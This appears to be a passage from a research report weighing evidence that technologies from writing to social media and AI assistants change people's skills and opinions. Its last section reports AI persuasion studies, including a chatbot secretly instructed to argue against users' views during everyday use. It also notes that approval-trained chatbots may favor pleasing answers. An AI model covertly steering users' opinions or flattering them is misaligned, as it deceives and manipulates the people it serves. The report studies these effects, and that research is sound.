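The best-known recent evidence about children comes from a research letter by the pediatrician Jason Nagata and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in October 2025. They used two years of data on 6,554 American children who were nine or ten at the start, and identified three groups by social media use (Langreo, 2025, *Kids’ Social Media Use Linked to Lower Reading and Memory Scores*). About 58 percent spent almost no time on social media throughout. Another 37 percent were spending about an hour more per day by age 13, and 6 percent about three hours more.

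The table gives the average differences in points from children who used almost no social media, as reported in HealthDay's *Increasing Social Media Use in Early Teen Years Tied to Cognitive Performance* (2025).

| Test | About one more hour a day | About three more hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Reading words aloud | −1.39 | −1.68 |
| Memory for a sequence of pictures | −2.03 | −4.51 |
| Vocabulary | −2.09 | −3.85 |
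| Overall score | −0.85 | −1.76 |

Dan Florell, a psychologist who was not involved in the study, told Langreo that the differences were subtle and that the children still scored near the average. Nagata replied that the differences had built up over only two years, could grow with time, and could matter across millions of children.

A second study of the same cohort makes it easier to judge their size. Nagata, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Associations of adolescent social media use trajectories with spatial and verbal memory*, tested how many words 7,528 children could recall from a list of 15 that they heard five times, for a maximum score of 75. Children whose use rose a little recalled 1.4 fewer words than those who used almost no social media, and children whose use rose a lot recalled 1.9 fewer (standardized differences of 0.15 and 0.21). The study adjusted for each child's score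 on the same test two years earlier, so the gap isn't just a result of heavy users having had worse memories from the start. It also adjusted for family income, parents' education, symptoms of attention problems and depression, and other screen time.

Neither study can establish that social media caused the difference. The researchers measured use at the start, after one year and after two, and also gave the final tests in the second year. A child who lost interest in reading at eleven might have turned to a phone as a result, and the data would look the same. Families also differ in ways the researchers did not measure; Nagata and colleagues mention sleep, nutrition and exercise. Most platforms are restricted to people aged 13 or over, so parents who let a ten-year-old use one may also be more relaxed about bedtime or homework.

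The size of the differences gives another reason for doubt. By age 13, children in the three groups used social media for an average of 0.1, 0.8 and 3.1 hours a day. If each hour did the same harm, the heaviest users should have fallen behind by about four times as much as the middle group:

(3.1 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 4.3

They fell behind by only 1.4 times as much on the word list, and by 1.2 to 2.2 times as much on the tests in the table. This suggests that something other than social media explains the gap between children who use it and those who don't. However, the first hour could do most of the harm, perhaps by replacing the child's only half hour of reading. Children also report their screen time imprecisely. In earlier research with the same cohort, their reports correlated at only 0.49 with the screen time recorded by an app on their phones. Such errors could hide a steeper relationship.

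Some of the association is probably causal, since the arrival of 3G also lowered teenagers' test scores, and families did not choose when it arrived. That loss was smaller, but it averages in teenagers who hardly used the new networks. A trial would be better than more years of follow-up. Researchers could recruit about 800 families with ten-year-olds, pay a random half to delay the child's first social media account until 14, and test all the children at 16.

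### Leaving Facebook and Instagram before an election

In the weeks before the 2020 presidential election, researchers paid thousands of Americans to stay off Facebook or Instagram. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who had been spending more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. Researchers offered a random 27 percent of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, and the rest $25 to do so for one week. Most people in the six-week group complied, with 15 to 20 percent using the platform on a typical day, compared with about 90 percent before the experiment.

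People who left Facebook knew less about the news. Their ability to tell real recent events from invented ones fell by 0.10 standard deviations, almost a fifth of the gap between people with and without a college degree. They were less likely to know, for example, that undercover agents had foiled a plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan. But they may have become better at rejecting false stories, such as the claim that millions of people had cast fraudulent ballots. That improvement was 0.04 standard deviations and was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. Overall political knowledge, which combined these results with a test of what people knew about the candidates' policies, hardly changed.

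Leaving either platform barely affected how people felt about the other party. Affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other, shrank by 0.03 standard deviations, and the true effect could be zero. For disagreement over issues such as immigration and policing, the data rule out a change of more than 0.04 standard deviations in either direction. Neither belief in the fairness of the election nor turnout changed. People took part in politics less, mainly because they posted less about it and signed fewer online petitions.

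The result with the largest practical implications is also one of the least certain. Leaving Facebook appeared to lower Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote among participants by about 1.2 percentage points, enough to decide a close state. The effect narrowly missed the significance threshold set in advance. Participants' opinion of Trump hardly changed, and a change that small would normally accompany a shift in votes less than a third as large as the estimate. The true effect is therefore probably smaller than estimated, and there may have been none.

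An earlier experiment, published by Hunt Allcott and colleagues in 2020, found somewhat larger effects. Before the 2018 midterm elections, they randomly assigned 2,897 Facebook users to deactivate their accounts or keep using them. Leaving Facebook reduced disagreement over issues by 0.10 standard deviations and also made people less informed about the news. Allcott and colleagues suggest that leaving one website made less difference in 2020 because people heard about the presidential election everywhere. The two surveys also asked about different issues.

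The researchers questioned participants again in December 2020, about a month after the six weeks ended, and found no delayed effects on polarization, opinions of Trump or belief in the election's fairness. The clearest aftereffect was that people paid to leave Facebook for six weeks spent 23 percent less time on it than the comparison group between the end of the experiment and the end of the year.

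Meta, which owns both platforms, paid for the 2020 study, and some of its employees were among the authors. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta had no right to block publication. Self-selection is a bigger concern, because Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users and fewer than 53,000 agreed to join and were willing to deactivate. People who wouldn't give up Facebook for $150 are the ones critics worry about most, and they might respond differently to deactivation.

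### Changing what people see

Other experiments in the same collaboration let people stay on the platforms but changed their feeds, the streams of posts they see when they log in. An algorithm normally chooses and orders these posts, but Andrew Guess and colleagues showed a random group of users the newest posts first. According to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), a summary from IDDP, an institute at George Washington University, these users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. So the algorithm had been filtering out some of the material that critics accuse it of spreading.

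In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut the posts that users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Another experiment removed posts that friends had passed on from others. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, none of the changes in the three experiments affected people's political attitudes.

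The participants had used Facebook for years before the researchers changed their feeds. The algorithm may never have influenced them, or it may have changed their opinions years earlier and the changes lasted, so this result may not be the good news that many commentators took it to be.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Researchers could separate these two possibilities on the social network X, formerly Twitter, because its users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one feed or the other for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed, and the experiment switched the algorithm on for half of them and off for about half of the other users.

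News organizations supplied 27 percent of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11 percent in the algorithmic one. The algorithmic feed had more posts from political activists, and its share of conservative posts was about 17 percent, up from 15 percent in the chronological feed.

The table gives the effect of each switch in standard deviations. For political opinions, positive numbers are shifts in a conservative direction.

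| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| All policy and news opinions combined | 0.12 | 0.02 (may be zero) |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 (may be zero) |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Views on Ukraine closer to Russia's | 0.12 | 0.01 (may be zero) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
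| Use of and engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 (may be zero) |

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. For example, an average of 25 percent of people switched to the algorithm endorsed statements that the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who kept the chronological feed. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. The margin of error for the combined measure runs from about −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out a return anywhere near as large as the original shift.

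Nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off, so the results are not direct evidence of a lasting change in opinion. The people who lost the algorithm had already been using it, and they might never have been susceptible to it. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for age, education and other background differences between the two groups. They acknowledge that people who take the trouble to choose a chronological feed may also differ in personality and may react differently to the same posts.

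The researchers' explanation is that users who got the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts also appear in a chronological feed. At the end of the experiment, posts by conservative accounts were 60 percent more common in these users' chronological feeds than in those of users who had never switched. Someone who later turned the algorithm off would still see posts by the activists they had started following while it was on.

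If this is right, the lasting change is partly in the feed and only indirectly in the person. Opinions might drift back if users unfollowed those accounts. The Italians who stayed loyal to Berlusconi's channels long after every town could receive them may be a similar case, since they too kept getting their news from a source they first found by accident. Why an opinion lasts may matter little in practice, except for predicting what would undo the change, since restoring a neutral feed wouldn't be enough while users still follow those accounts.

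A longer version of the experiment could settle the question. Researchers would switch the algorithm on for people with chronological feeds, switch it off after seven weeks, and survey them again six months later. They would also ask a random half to unfollow every account those participants had added in the meantime. If that half still held opinions further to the right than people who never had the algorithm, the change would be in the people themselves.

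### Likes as a reward for outrage

Social media may also change how people express their opinions. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), William Brady and colleagues used software to identify outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. People who received more likes and shares than usual for an outraged tweet were more likely to express outrage later. Users also adapted to the people around them. They expressed more outrage in politically extreme networks, where it was common, and likes influenced them less there.

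The tweets alone can't prove that likes were the cause, because a scandal that makes someone angry for a week also makes their followers quicker to like their posts. The researchers therefore ran two experiments with 240 people in a simulated social network where they controlled the feedback. Participants again learned to choose the posts that earned approval.

This is good evidence that approval can train people to express more outrage, but people can learn to write what their followers like without becoming angrier or judging others more harshly. The experiments also did not test whether people kept expressing outrage once the likes stopped.

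### Effects on a whole society

A trial on individuals compares people who use a platform with people who don't, while most of their friends still use it. It therefore misses anything the platform does to both groups. Suppose Facebook has made politicians and newspapers harsher, which has made everyone 0.5 standard deviations more hostile to the other party, and reading Facebook every day adds another 0.03. A trial would detect only the 0.03, because people who deactivate their accounts still hear the same politicians and read the same newspapers. Allcott and colleagues list this among their study's limitations, noting that removing the platform altogether could change what the media cover and how people get information.

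Trials can also exaggerate a platform's effects. Someone who quits Facebook on her own loses a source of news while her friends go on sharing stories there. If everyone quit, they might tell each other more in person or go back to reading newspapers, and the country might end up no less informed.

Natural experiments capture more of these effects because a transmitter or a 3G mast reaches a whole community at once. They can include effects on children who don't own a phone but sit in class with children who do. However, comparing towns misses effects on national politics, which reach every town regardless of its reception.

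Affective polarization in the United States has grown by an average of about 0.02 standard deviations a year since 1978, according to an estimate that Allcott and colleagues cite. Facebook did not exist for the first 25 years of that period, so social media can't have started the trend, though it could have helped sustain it. The reduction of 0.03 standard deviations after five extra weeks without Facebook, if it is real, would undo about a year and a half of that growth. To find out whether the effect is larger when friends leave together, researchers would have to assign whole schools, workplaces or towns to give up a platform at the same time.

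## Counting the cases

The table below sums up the evidence on six technologies, with a verdict on each of the four kinds of lasting change. A change can be a gain or a loss. Social media and smartphones share a row because people mostly use social media on their phones. The verdicts, and the rates calculated from them, are this report's estimates, and a reasonable reader could fill in several cells differently.

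A cell reads "shown" if a trial, a natural experiment or a comparison designed to rule out the main rival explanations found a change in more than one subgroup. The change must also have lasted well after people lost the tool, or after the comparison group got it too. Readers never give up reading, so writing meets this second requirement if adult readers differ from nonreaders on a test without any text.

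"Suggested" means the evidence points to a lasting change, but something else could explain the change, the people tested still had the technology, or good studies disagree. "Tested and not found" means researchers looked for a lasting change and found none. "Not tested" covers everything else, including effects researchers followed for only minutes or days.

| Technology | A specific skill | General ability | Knowledge of one's own limits | Opinions and standards |
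|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Shown | Tested and not found | Not tested | Not tested |
| Calculators | Suggested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Television | Suggested | Suggested | Not tested | Shown |
| Search engines | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPS | Suggested | Not tested | Suggested | Not tested |
| Social media and smartphones | Suggested | Suggested | Not tested | Suggested |

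Only two cells are marked "shown". Vai readers were better than nonreaders at explaining a game and at piecing together broken-up speech, and Italian towns that got commercial television early still voted differently from those that got it later, after 18 years of equal access.

Television's effect on general ability is the hardest case to judge. Army test scores fell slightly where commercial channels arrived early in Norway and Italy. But American children who got television early did no worse, and the Norwegians still had cable when they took the test.

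Some researchers would change the verdict on calculators to "tested and not found". *The calculator analogy* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) concludes from four meta-analyses that calculators did not generally erode skill, and that students who had practiced with them did no worse in exams without them. That would justify the change if the question were about skill at the end of a course. But researchers rarely tested the students again months later, and Dutch children became much worse at long division over two decades, for reasons nobody has separated.

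The row for search engines is empty because none of the many experiments followed people for long enough. Studies of broadband, and the trial that taught older adults to go online, lasted longer but measured the effect of the internet as a whole. The calculation therefore excludes search engines and covers the other five technologies.

### From the table to a rate

Two of the five technologies caused a lasting change that researchers have shown. The plain fraction is 40 percent, but plain fractions mislead when there are so few cases. If none of the five had changed anyone, the fraction would be zero, and five cases can't justify that much confidence. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds two imaginary technologies, one that changed its users and one that didn't. With *k* changes among *n* technologies, the estimate is

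(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2) = (2 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 43 percent

The rule amounts to assuming, before looking at any cases, that every rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. On that assumption, there is a 90 percent chance that the true rate lies between 15 and 73 percent.

Writing is a doubtful case, because nobody assigned the Vai script at random. Moving it to "suggested" leaves one change in five:

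(1 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 29 percent

The range is then 6 to 58 percent. If writing keeps its original verdict and the Dutch decline counts as a shown effect of calculators, the estimate rises to 57 percent, with a range of 27 to 85. Changing a single disputed verdict therefore moves the estimate by 14 percentage points.

How one treats the cells that read "suggested" matters more. Each of the five technologies has at least one cell that reads "shown" or "suggested", so someone who accepts any reasonable evidence would count five out of five and estimate 86 percent (61 to 99). Someone who accepts only strong evidence would estimate 43 percent from the same table.

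These rates cover any lasting change, but critics usually mean a loss. Neither of the shown changes is clearly a loss of ability, since the Vai readers gained skills and the Italians changed their votes. None of the five technologies has been shown to cause a loss of unaided ability, which gives an estimated rate of 14 percent (1 to 39). That estimate is above zero only because of the imaginary case. Suspected losses are much more common, with some evidence for all five technologies if the decline of oral epic counts as a loss from writing.

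The boldest claims are about general ability. Researchers have tested for some lasting effect on it from only three technologies: writing, television, and social media and smartphones. They have not clearly shown that any of the three changed it, so the estimate is 1/5, or 20 percent (1 to 53). If television's small effect on army test scores counts as a clear change, the estimate is 40 percent (10 to 75).

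Studies showed a change in opinions for one of two technologies. The estimate is therefore 50 percent, but the range of 14 to 86 percent is so wide that it is hardly better than a guess. These studies measured votes and political views, and none tested whether people had changed their standards for what makes an answer good or honest.

### What distorts the count

Under the coding rule, a single good study is enough for "shown", so a technology that attracts many researchers has more chances to be coded that way. Striking results are also easier to publish than dull ones. Experiments had suggested, for example, that a phone on the desk reduces its owner's attention even when nobody touches it. But Žnidarič and colleagues report that, according to recent meta-analyses, publication bias badly affects this literature and the phone's effect is often indistinguishable from zero.

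Their own review collects only evidence of harm, so its count of 937 papers doesn't show how common harm is. The count could be just as high if harm were rare.

The cases are also few, and they overlap. A phone contains a calculator, a map, a search engine and a dozen social networks, so the same teenagers supply evidence for several rows. Five overlapping cases provide less information than five separate ones, so the true ranges should be wider than those given above.

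The choice of technologies affects the result too. The table leaves out novels, radio, film and comic books, all of which had their critics. If researchers had tested these four as thoroughly as television and found no lasting change, the count would be two in nine, and the estimate would fall to 3/11, or 27 percent.

Of the table's 24 cells, 13 are marked "not tested". Anyone who treats those cells as "no effect" will conclude that technologies rarely change people, because only 2 of the 24 cells (8 percent) are marked "shown". Among the 11 cells with some evidence, the share is 18 percent.

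Gaps like these are systematic, because researchers prefer to study harms that are easy to identify. In *Brainrot*, for example, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. They found 10 on threats to users' thinking or mental health and none on the loss of skills. They suggest that one reason is that violent or sexual output is visible on the screen, while damage to someone's thinking is hard to spot early. A future historian would be wrong to take this lack of findings as evidence that AI did little harm of this kind.

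Losses also disappear from the record when people stop valuing the skill. Few schools would now test whether pupils can recite an epic, so test results wouldn't show that the ability had declined. Voinea and colleagues quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who supposed that schools adapted to calculators by changing what they tested in mathematics. That may have been sensible, but it means that scores no longer reflect any decline in the skills that were dropped. This makes lasting losses look rarer than they were, while the preference for striking results makes changes look more common, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

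### Do false alarms count as evidence?

Many people skip this counting and argue from the history of the warnings. In 1941 the American pediatrician Mary Preston studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema. She compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. Many parents today would be glad to have their children listen to a radio play instead of using their phones.

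Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, tells this story and argues that such panics follow a cycle. The public starts to worry about what a new technology does to children. Politicians gain attention by sharing the worry, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have little theory to build on, so they repeat the questions their predecessors asked about the last technology. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and the worry shifts to it.

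Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, respond to an economic model in which people who rely on AI stop adding to shared knowledge, which eventually collapses. They argue that people feared similar things of writing, printing, the telephone and the internet, and that each confident prediction of mental decline turned out to be false. They conclude, as many readers of this history do, that the record should lower our expectation of harm from any new technology, though they grant that it can't prove the latest alarm false.

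Orben's history gives this argument less support than it seems to. In her account, the fears about radio, comic books, television and video games faded because people lost interest when something newer came along, not because evidence settled them. She also expects that someone will eventually invent a technology that really is harmful. She doubts that policymakers can predict the effects of new technologies from past ones, and that doubt applies to the calculation above as well.

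The claim that each prediction proved false is also too strong, since only one cell in the table reads "tested and not found". Kallel and El Louadi point out that the calculator did not destroy mathematicians, but critics were worried about ordinary pupils' arithmetic. They also say that writing extended memory by storing it outside the head. That is true when people have a book to consult, but it leaves open how well they remember without one.

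Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, also treat the record of earlier tools as a reason to expect little harm, partly because hardly anyone thinks literacy diminished the human mind. This is weak evidence, because nearly everyone judging literacy can read, and learning to read may have shaped their judgment.

Some predictions may have failed because people acted on them. In 1982 most American elementary teachers still kept calculators out of mathematics lessons, and their pupils kept practicing arithmetic by hand. If those pupils kept their skills, the warning about calculators may still have been correct about what would have happened if teachers had allowed them. Kallel and El Louadi credit the good outcomes to people and institutions that adapted.

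A more basic problem is that an alarm is informative only if critics raise it more often about harmful technologies than about harmless ones. Imagine ten technologies, three of which do lasting damage, and critics who denounce all ten. The chance that any one of them is harmful is 30 percent both before and after the critics speak. Seven of the ten warnings are false, but that is no reason to put the chance of harm from an eleventh technology below 30 percent. If every new technology causes the same fear, as Kallel and El Louadi say, the sensible response is to ignore the fear and look at how the technologies turned out.

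The psychiatrist Scott Alexander adds on his blog Astral Codex Ten that a list of false alarms is only half of the necessary data. People worried too little about tobacco and leaded gasoline, which killed or poisoned many of them. Anyone arguing from past panics would have to show that needless panics outnumber ignored dangers, and Alexander thinks hardly anyone has tried. He also notes that a list compiled to make a point proves almost nothing, since everyone already knew that some fears did not come true. The same applies to lists of warnings that did.

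The blogger algon33 gives a list of that second kind in *the doomers were right*. Machines put textile workers out of work, coffee houses helped revolutionaries organize, and books left fewer people able to recite epic poems. On this view, much of what the critics predicted happened, and later generations decided the benefits were worth it. The epic poetry example fits the evidence reasonably well. But algon33 also asserts that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works, and no study in the table comes close to showing that. Several other examples, such as the textile workers, have nothing to do with memory or judgment.

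Still, algon33 is right that a society can get used to a change that really happened. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* describes "privacy panic cycles" over technologies from early portable cameras to drones, in which the worry faded once people accepted the device. The camera's critics were right that strangers would be able to photograph people in the street, but people came to mind this less. Familiarity alone may explain part of the change, since *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that people with personal experience of a new technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young.

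People who raise alarms today often concede too much to the argument from history. Zach Rausch, who worked with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt on a book about smartphones and teenagers' mental health, told Fortune that skepticism based on past panics is justified, but that this time is different. He could have asked the skeptics which earlier fears anyone had properly tested. For most of the fears in the table, they would struggle to name a study that followed people for long enough.

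## Whether AI assistants belong in the same class

On one view, AI is another tool for cognitive offloading, and the record of earlier tools is the best guide to its effects. People use chatbots much as they use calculators and search engines, to save themselves mental work. The warnings are also similar. Critics could have asked the title question of the South China Morning Post's *Is artificial intelligence causing a rise in natural human stupidity?* (2026) about almost any of the earlier technologies. The article said that AI help had worsened people's results "in the long run", although the experiment it described tested them within minutes. Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* (2026) describes a paper whose title mentions cognitive harm, although its experiments measured only confidence and reliance on AI.

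One argument against putting AI assistants in the same class as earlier technologies is that people can hand over more of their thinking to them. A calculator carries out a step that its user has chosen, while a chatbot can choose the steps, write the argument and assess the conclusion. Barcaui argues in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* that people can offload whole processes this way, such as comprehension and synthesis. A chatbot also adapts to its user during a conversation. Developers train it on human approval, which may favor answers that please people immediately over answers that teach them.

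Each of these features has a precedent. Newspapers and television supply arguments and verdicts, and social media feeds adapt to each person and favor whatever holds that person's attention. But no earlier technology combined all of these features and also did people's schoolwork. The combination matters only if AI changes people more than the older tools did, or faster.

A forecaster who leaves AI out of the class would have no base rate and would have to rely on arguments alone. The alternative is to keep AI in the class and adjust the base rate, as rail planners do with theirs.

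### Thirty months of Chinese exam results

The largest study of unaided ability comes from a county in central China. In June 2025 the local education bureau asked students in nine secondary schools when they had first used generative AI. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) matched the answers of 26,811 students to 30 months of homework and exam records. About 80 percent had started using AI by the time of the survey. Like the study of Norwegian cable television, the paper compared changes over time, here between students who had started using AI and students who never did.

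After six months of AI use, homework scores were 18 percent higher and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20 percent lower. Scores on the high school and college entrance exams fell more slowly because those exams cover several years of material. Among students who had used AI for at least two years, scores were 24 percent lower on the high school entrance exam and 18 percent lower on the college one. Across all users, many of whom had started recently, the average loss on each exam was about 7 percent.

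Students chose whether to use AI, so something else might have both lowered their scores and led them to use it. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* gives the example of children whose parents move away for work. But users and nonusers had almost identical exam scores before the users started, and the two groups' scores had moved in parallel. Also, only five students who weren't using AI had their scores fall by more than 20 percent over six months, even though hardly anyone used AI in the first part of the period. Family troubles and similar shocks therefore probably explain little of the loss.

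The starting dates are a bigger problem. Some students had to recall a month almost three years earlier. Teachers told them to look up when they had registered for an AI tool, but nobody checked whether they did. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Doubao, one of the most popular tools in the county, in August 2023. Yet one group of students in the paper reported starting in October 2022, and by early 2023 their exam scores were already about 25 percent lower than expected. It is unclear what they were using, and they may have counted an older homework app as AI or remembered the wrong date.

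Strömberg and colleagues argue that if students had reported dates that were too late, their scores would have started falling before the reported month, and the scores did not. This is reassuring but a little surprising, because people usually misremember dates in both directions, which should blur the start of a decline.

The evidence for the two-year result is weaker than for the monthly one. Students take each entrance exam only once, so the researchers couldn't check whether users' scores on it were already diverging before they started using AI. The result also depends on students who had started using AI by June 2023, when few had, and their start dates are the most doubtful.

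The monthly loss equals 1.4 standard deviations, which would put the average user below about 92 percent of nonusers. The World Bank calls this extraordinarily large and compares it with a gain of 0.31 standard deviations from AI tutoring in Nigeria. The figure is this large partly because it uses each student's average over seven to nine subjects. These averages vary less between students than scores in a single subject, so dividing by their smaller standard deviation gives a larger effect size. In mathematics alone, the loss is 0.84 standard deviations.

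Even that effect is large for missed homework alone to explain. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that users spent 2.2 to 2.8 fewer hours a week on homework, out of 42 to 44 hours of study. They suggest that these students also handed smaller tasks to AI during the week and learned less in class because they had practiced less.

After more than five months of use, 81 percent of users were finishing their homework in less than 50 minutes, faster than almost any nonuser. Users who took as long as nonusers did about as well in exams. This doesn't show that AI is harmless to students who keep working, because those students may have had stricter parents or known better how to study. There were also few of them at the longest homework times. After five months, only four users ever spent more than 65 minutes on their homework, according to an email from Strömberg quoted in *The 50 Percent Problem*,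 an essay by a critic of AI in schools.

The loss after five months of use shrank from about 25 percent in early 2023 to 16 percent in June 2025, while the tools became much more capable. This suggests that better AI does not always do more harm. Students or teachers may have been adapting.

### Trials that took the chatbot away

Randomized trials avoid self-selection by students. The closest match to the calculator trials took place in a Turkish high school in the fall of 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. One group practiced with textbooks and notes, another with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with GPT Tutor, which gave hints but not answers.

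All three groups then took the same test without help. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, one version of the paper, reports that students who had used GPT Base scored 17 percent lower than those who had never had AI. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, conclude that these students had used the chatbot as a "crutch". Most of the loss disappeared with GPT Tutor. Both programs ran on GPT-4, so the loss depended on how the chatbot responded.

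The Turkish test came straight after practice, whereas Barcaui tested students 45 days after the learning phase. In Barcaui's trial, 120 Brazilian business students had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence. A random half could use ChatGPT, and the rest had to work without AI. On the surprise test, the ChatGPT group answered 57.5 percent of the questions correctly and the other group 68.5 percent (*d* = 0.68, interval 0.24 to 1.12).

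This is one of the few findings on AI in which the effect lasts beyond the session, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, and nobody monitored whether the comparison group avoided AI. Each student prepared one topic, but the test covered every topic, so many questions may have concerned material students had only heard about in classmates' talks.

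The paper also claims that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, but the students took no test right after learning. The paper assumes in its forgetting curves that everyone started at 100 percent, when the ChatGPT group may have learned less in the first place. That group studied for 3.2 hours on average, compared with 5.8 in the other group, and adjusting for study time reduced the gap from 11 percentage points to 6.5. But if a tool mainly makes people stop studying sooner, the unadjusted gap is the better measure of the effect of giving it to students.

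### Giving up after ten minutes of help

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether AI also makes people give up more easily. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments. In the first two, people solved fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group could use a chatbot that had been given each solution. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. People could skip a problem without penalty.

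| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (may be no difference) |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result is inflated. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people with the chatbot could pass by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check together removed 26 percent of the comparison group and only 3 percent of the AI group, so more weak students remained in the AI group. The second experiment used a pretest that everyone took without the chatbot, and the gap in solved problems fell from 17 points to 6 (*d* = 0.20). The difference in skipping was no longer significant, so the evidence on persistence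 is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers. These people later solved 65 percent of the problems when working alone, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the comparison group. The two kinds of user had similar pretest scores, but they chose how to use the chatbot, so the gap may exist because people who ask for answers care less about the task.

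The participants can't have lost the ability to do fractions in ten minutes. They had practiced less than the comparison group and had just lost a tool they were counting on. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers also change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder than before. They say they don't know whether any of these effects last for hours or days. By October 2026 the study had passed peer review, according to Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes*, but nobody had retested the participants.

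### Experienced doctors without their software

All these studies involve people who were learning or doing short exercises. The best-known evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals have introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether doctors do worse without the AI after working with it.

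In that study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors at four Polish centers performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the centers introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. The confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist.

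If AI caused the drop, it would count against the idea that people keep a skill they learned before they got the tool. In Krakauer's model, highly skilled people mostly ignore a tool, but these doctors may not have been able to, since the software marks the screen whether or not they want help.

However, the study had no comparison group of centers without AI, so a change in patients or season could also have caused the drop. The researchers were surprised that detection fell most in the centers that had started with the highest rates. Chance alone could produce this pattern, because a center that has an unusually good three months will usually do worse in the next three. This effect doesn't explain why the average across all four centers fell, unless the earlier months were unusually good everywhere.

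Results for beginners are different again. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that, among six doctors, those who had trained with AI had better quality measures. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but software that marks adenomas may teach beginners what they look like, much as hints helped the Turkish students.

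### Changing people's opinions

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers pay people to discuss a political topic with a chatbot that tries to change their minds. The effects are large for such short exposure. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that a conversation of about six minutes moved Americans' support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points out of 100. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which had 19,145 participants, found that chatbots persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did.

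But people rarely ask a chatbot to argue with them about politics. So for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for everyday purposes. After four weeks, a random group got a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The others kept the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

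Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, these effects equal shifts of 1 percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7) and 21 points (17 to 25), respectively.

The covert version had few chances to raise the subject. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject. Even those who heard its arguments moved by only about 0.07, perhaps because a sentence or two in a conversation about something else is easy to ignore.

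The 21-point shift comes from answers people gave right after the conversation. Velez and colleagues had planned to survey everyone again four weeks later, but canceled the follow-up because the covert effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows whether the large shift lasted even a day.

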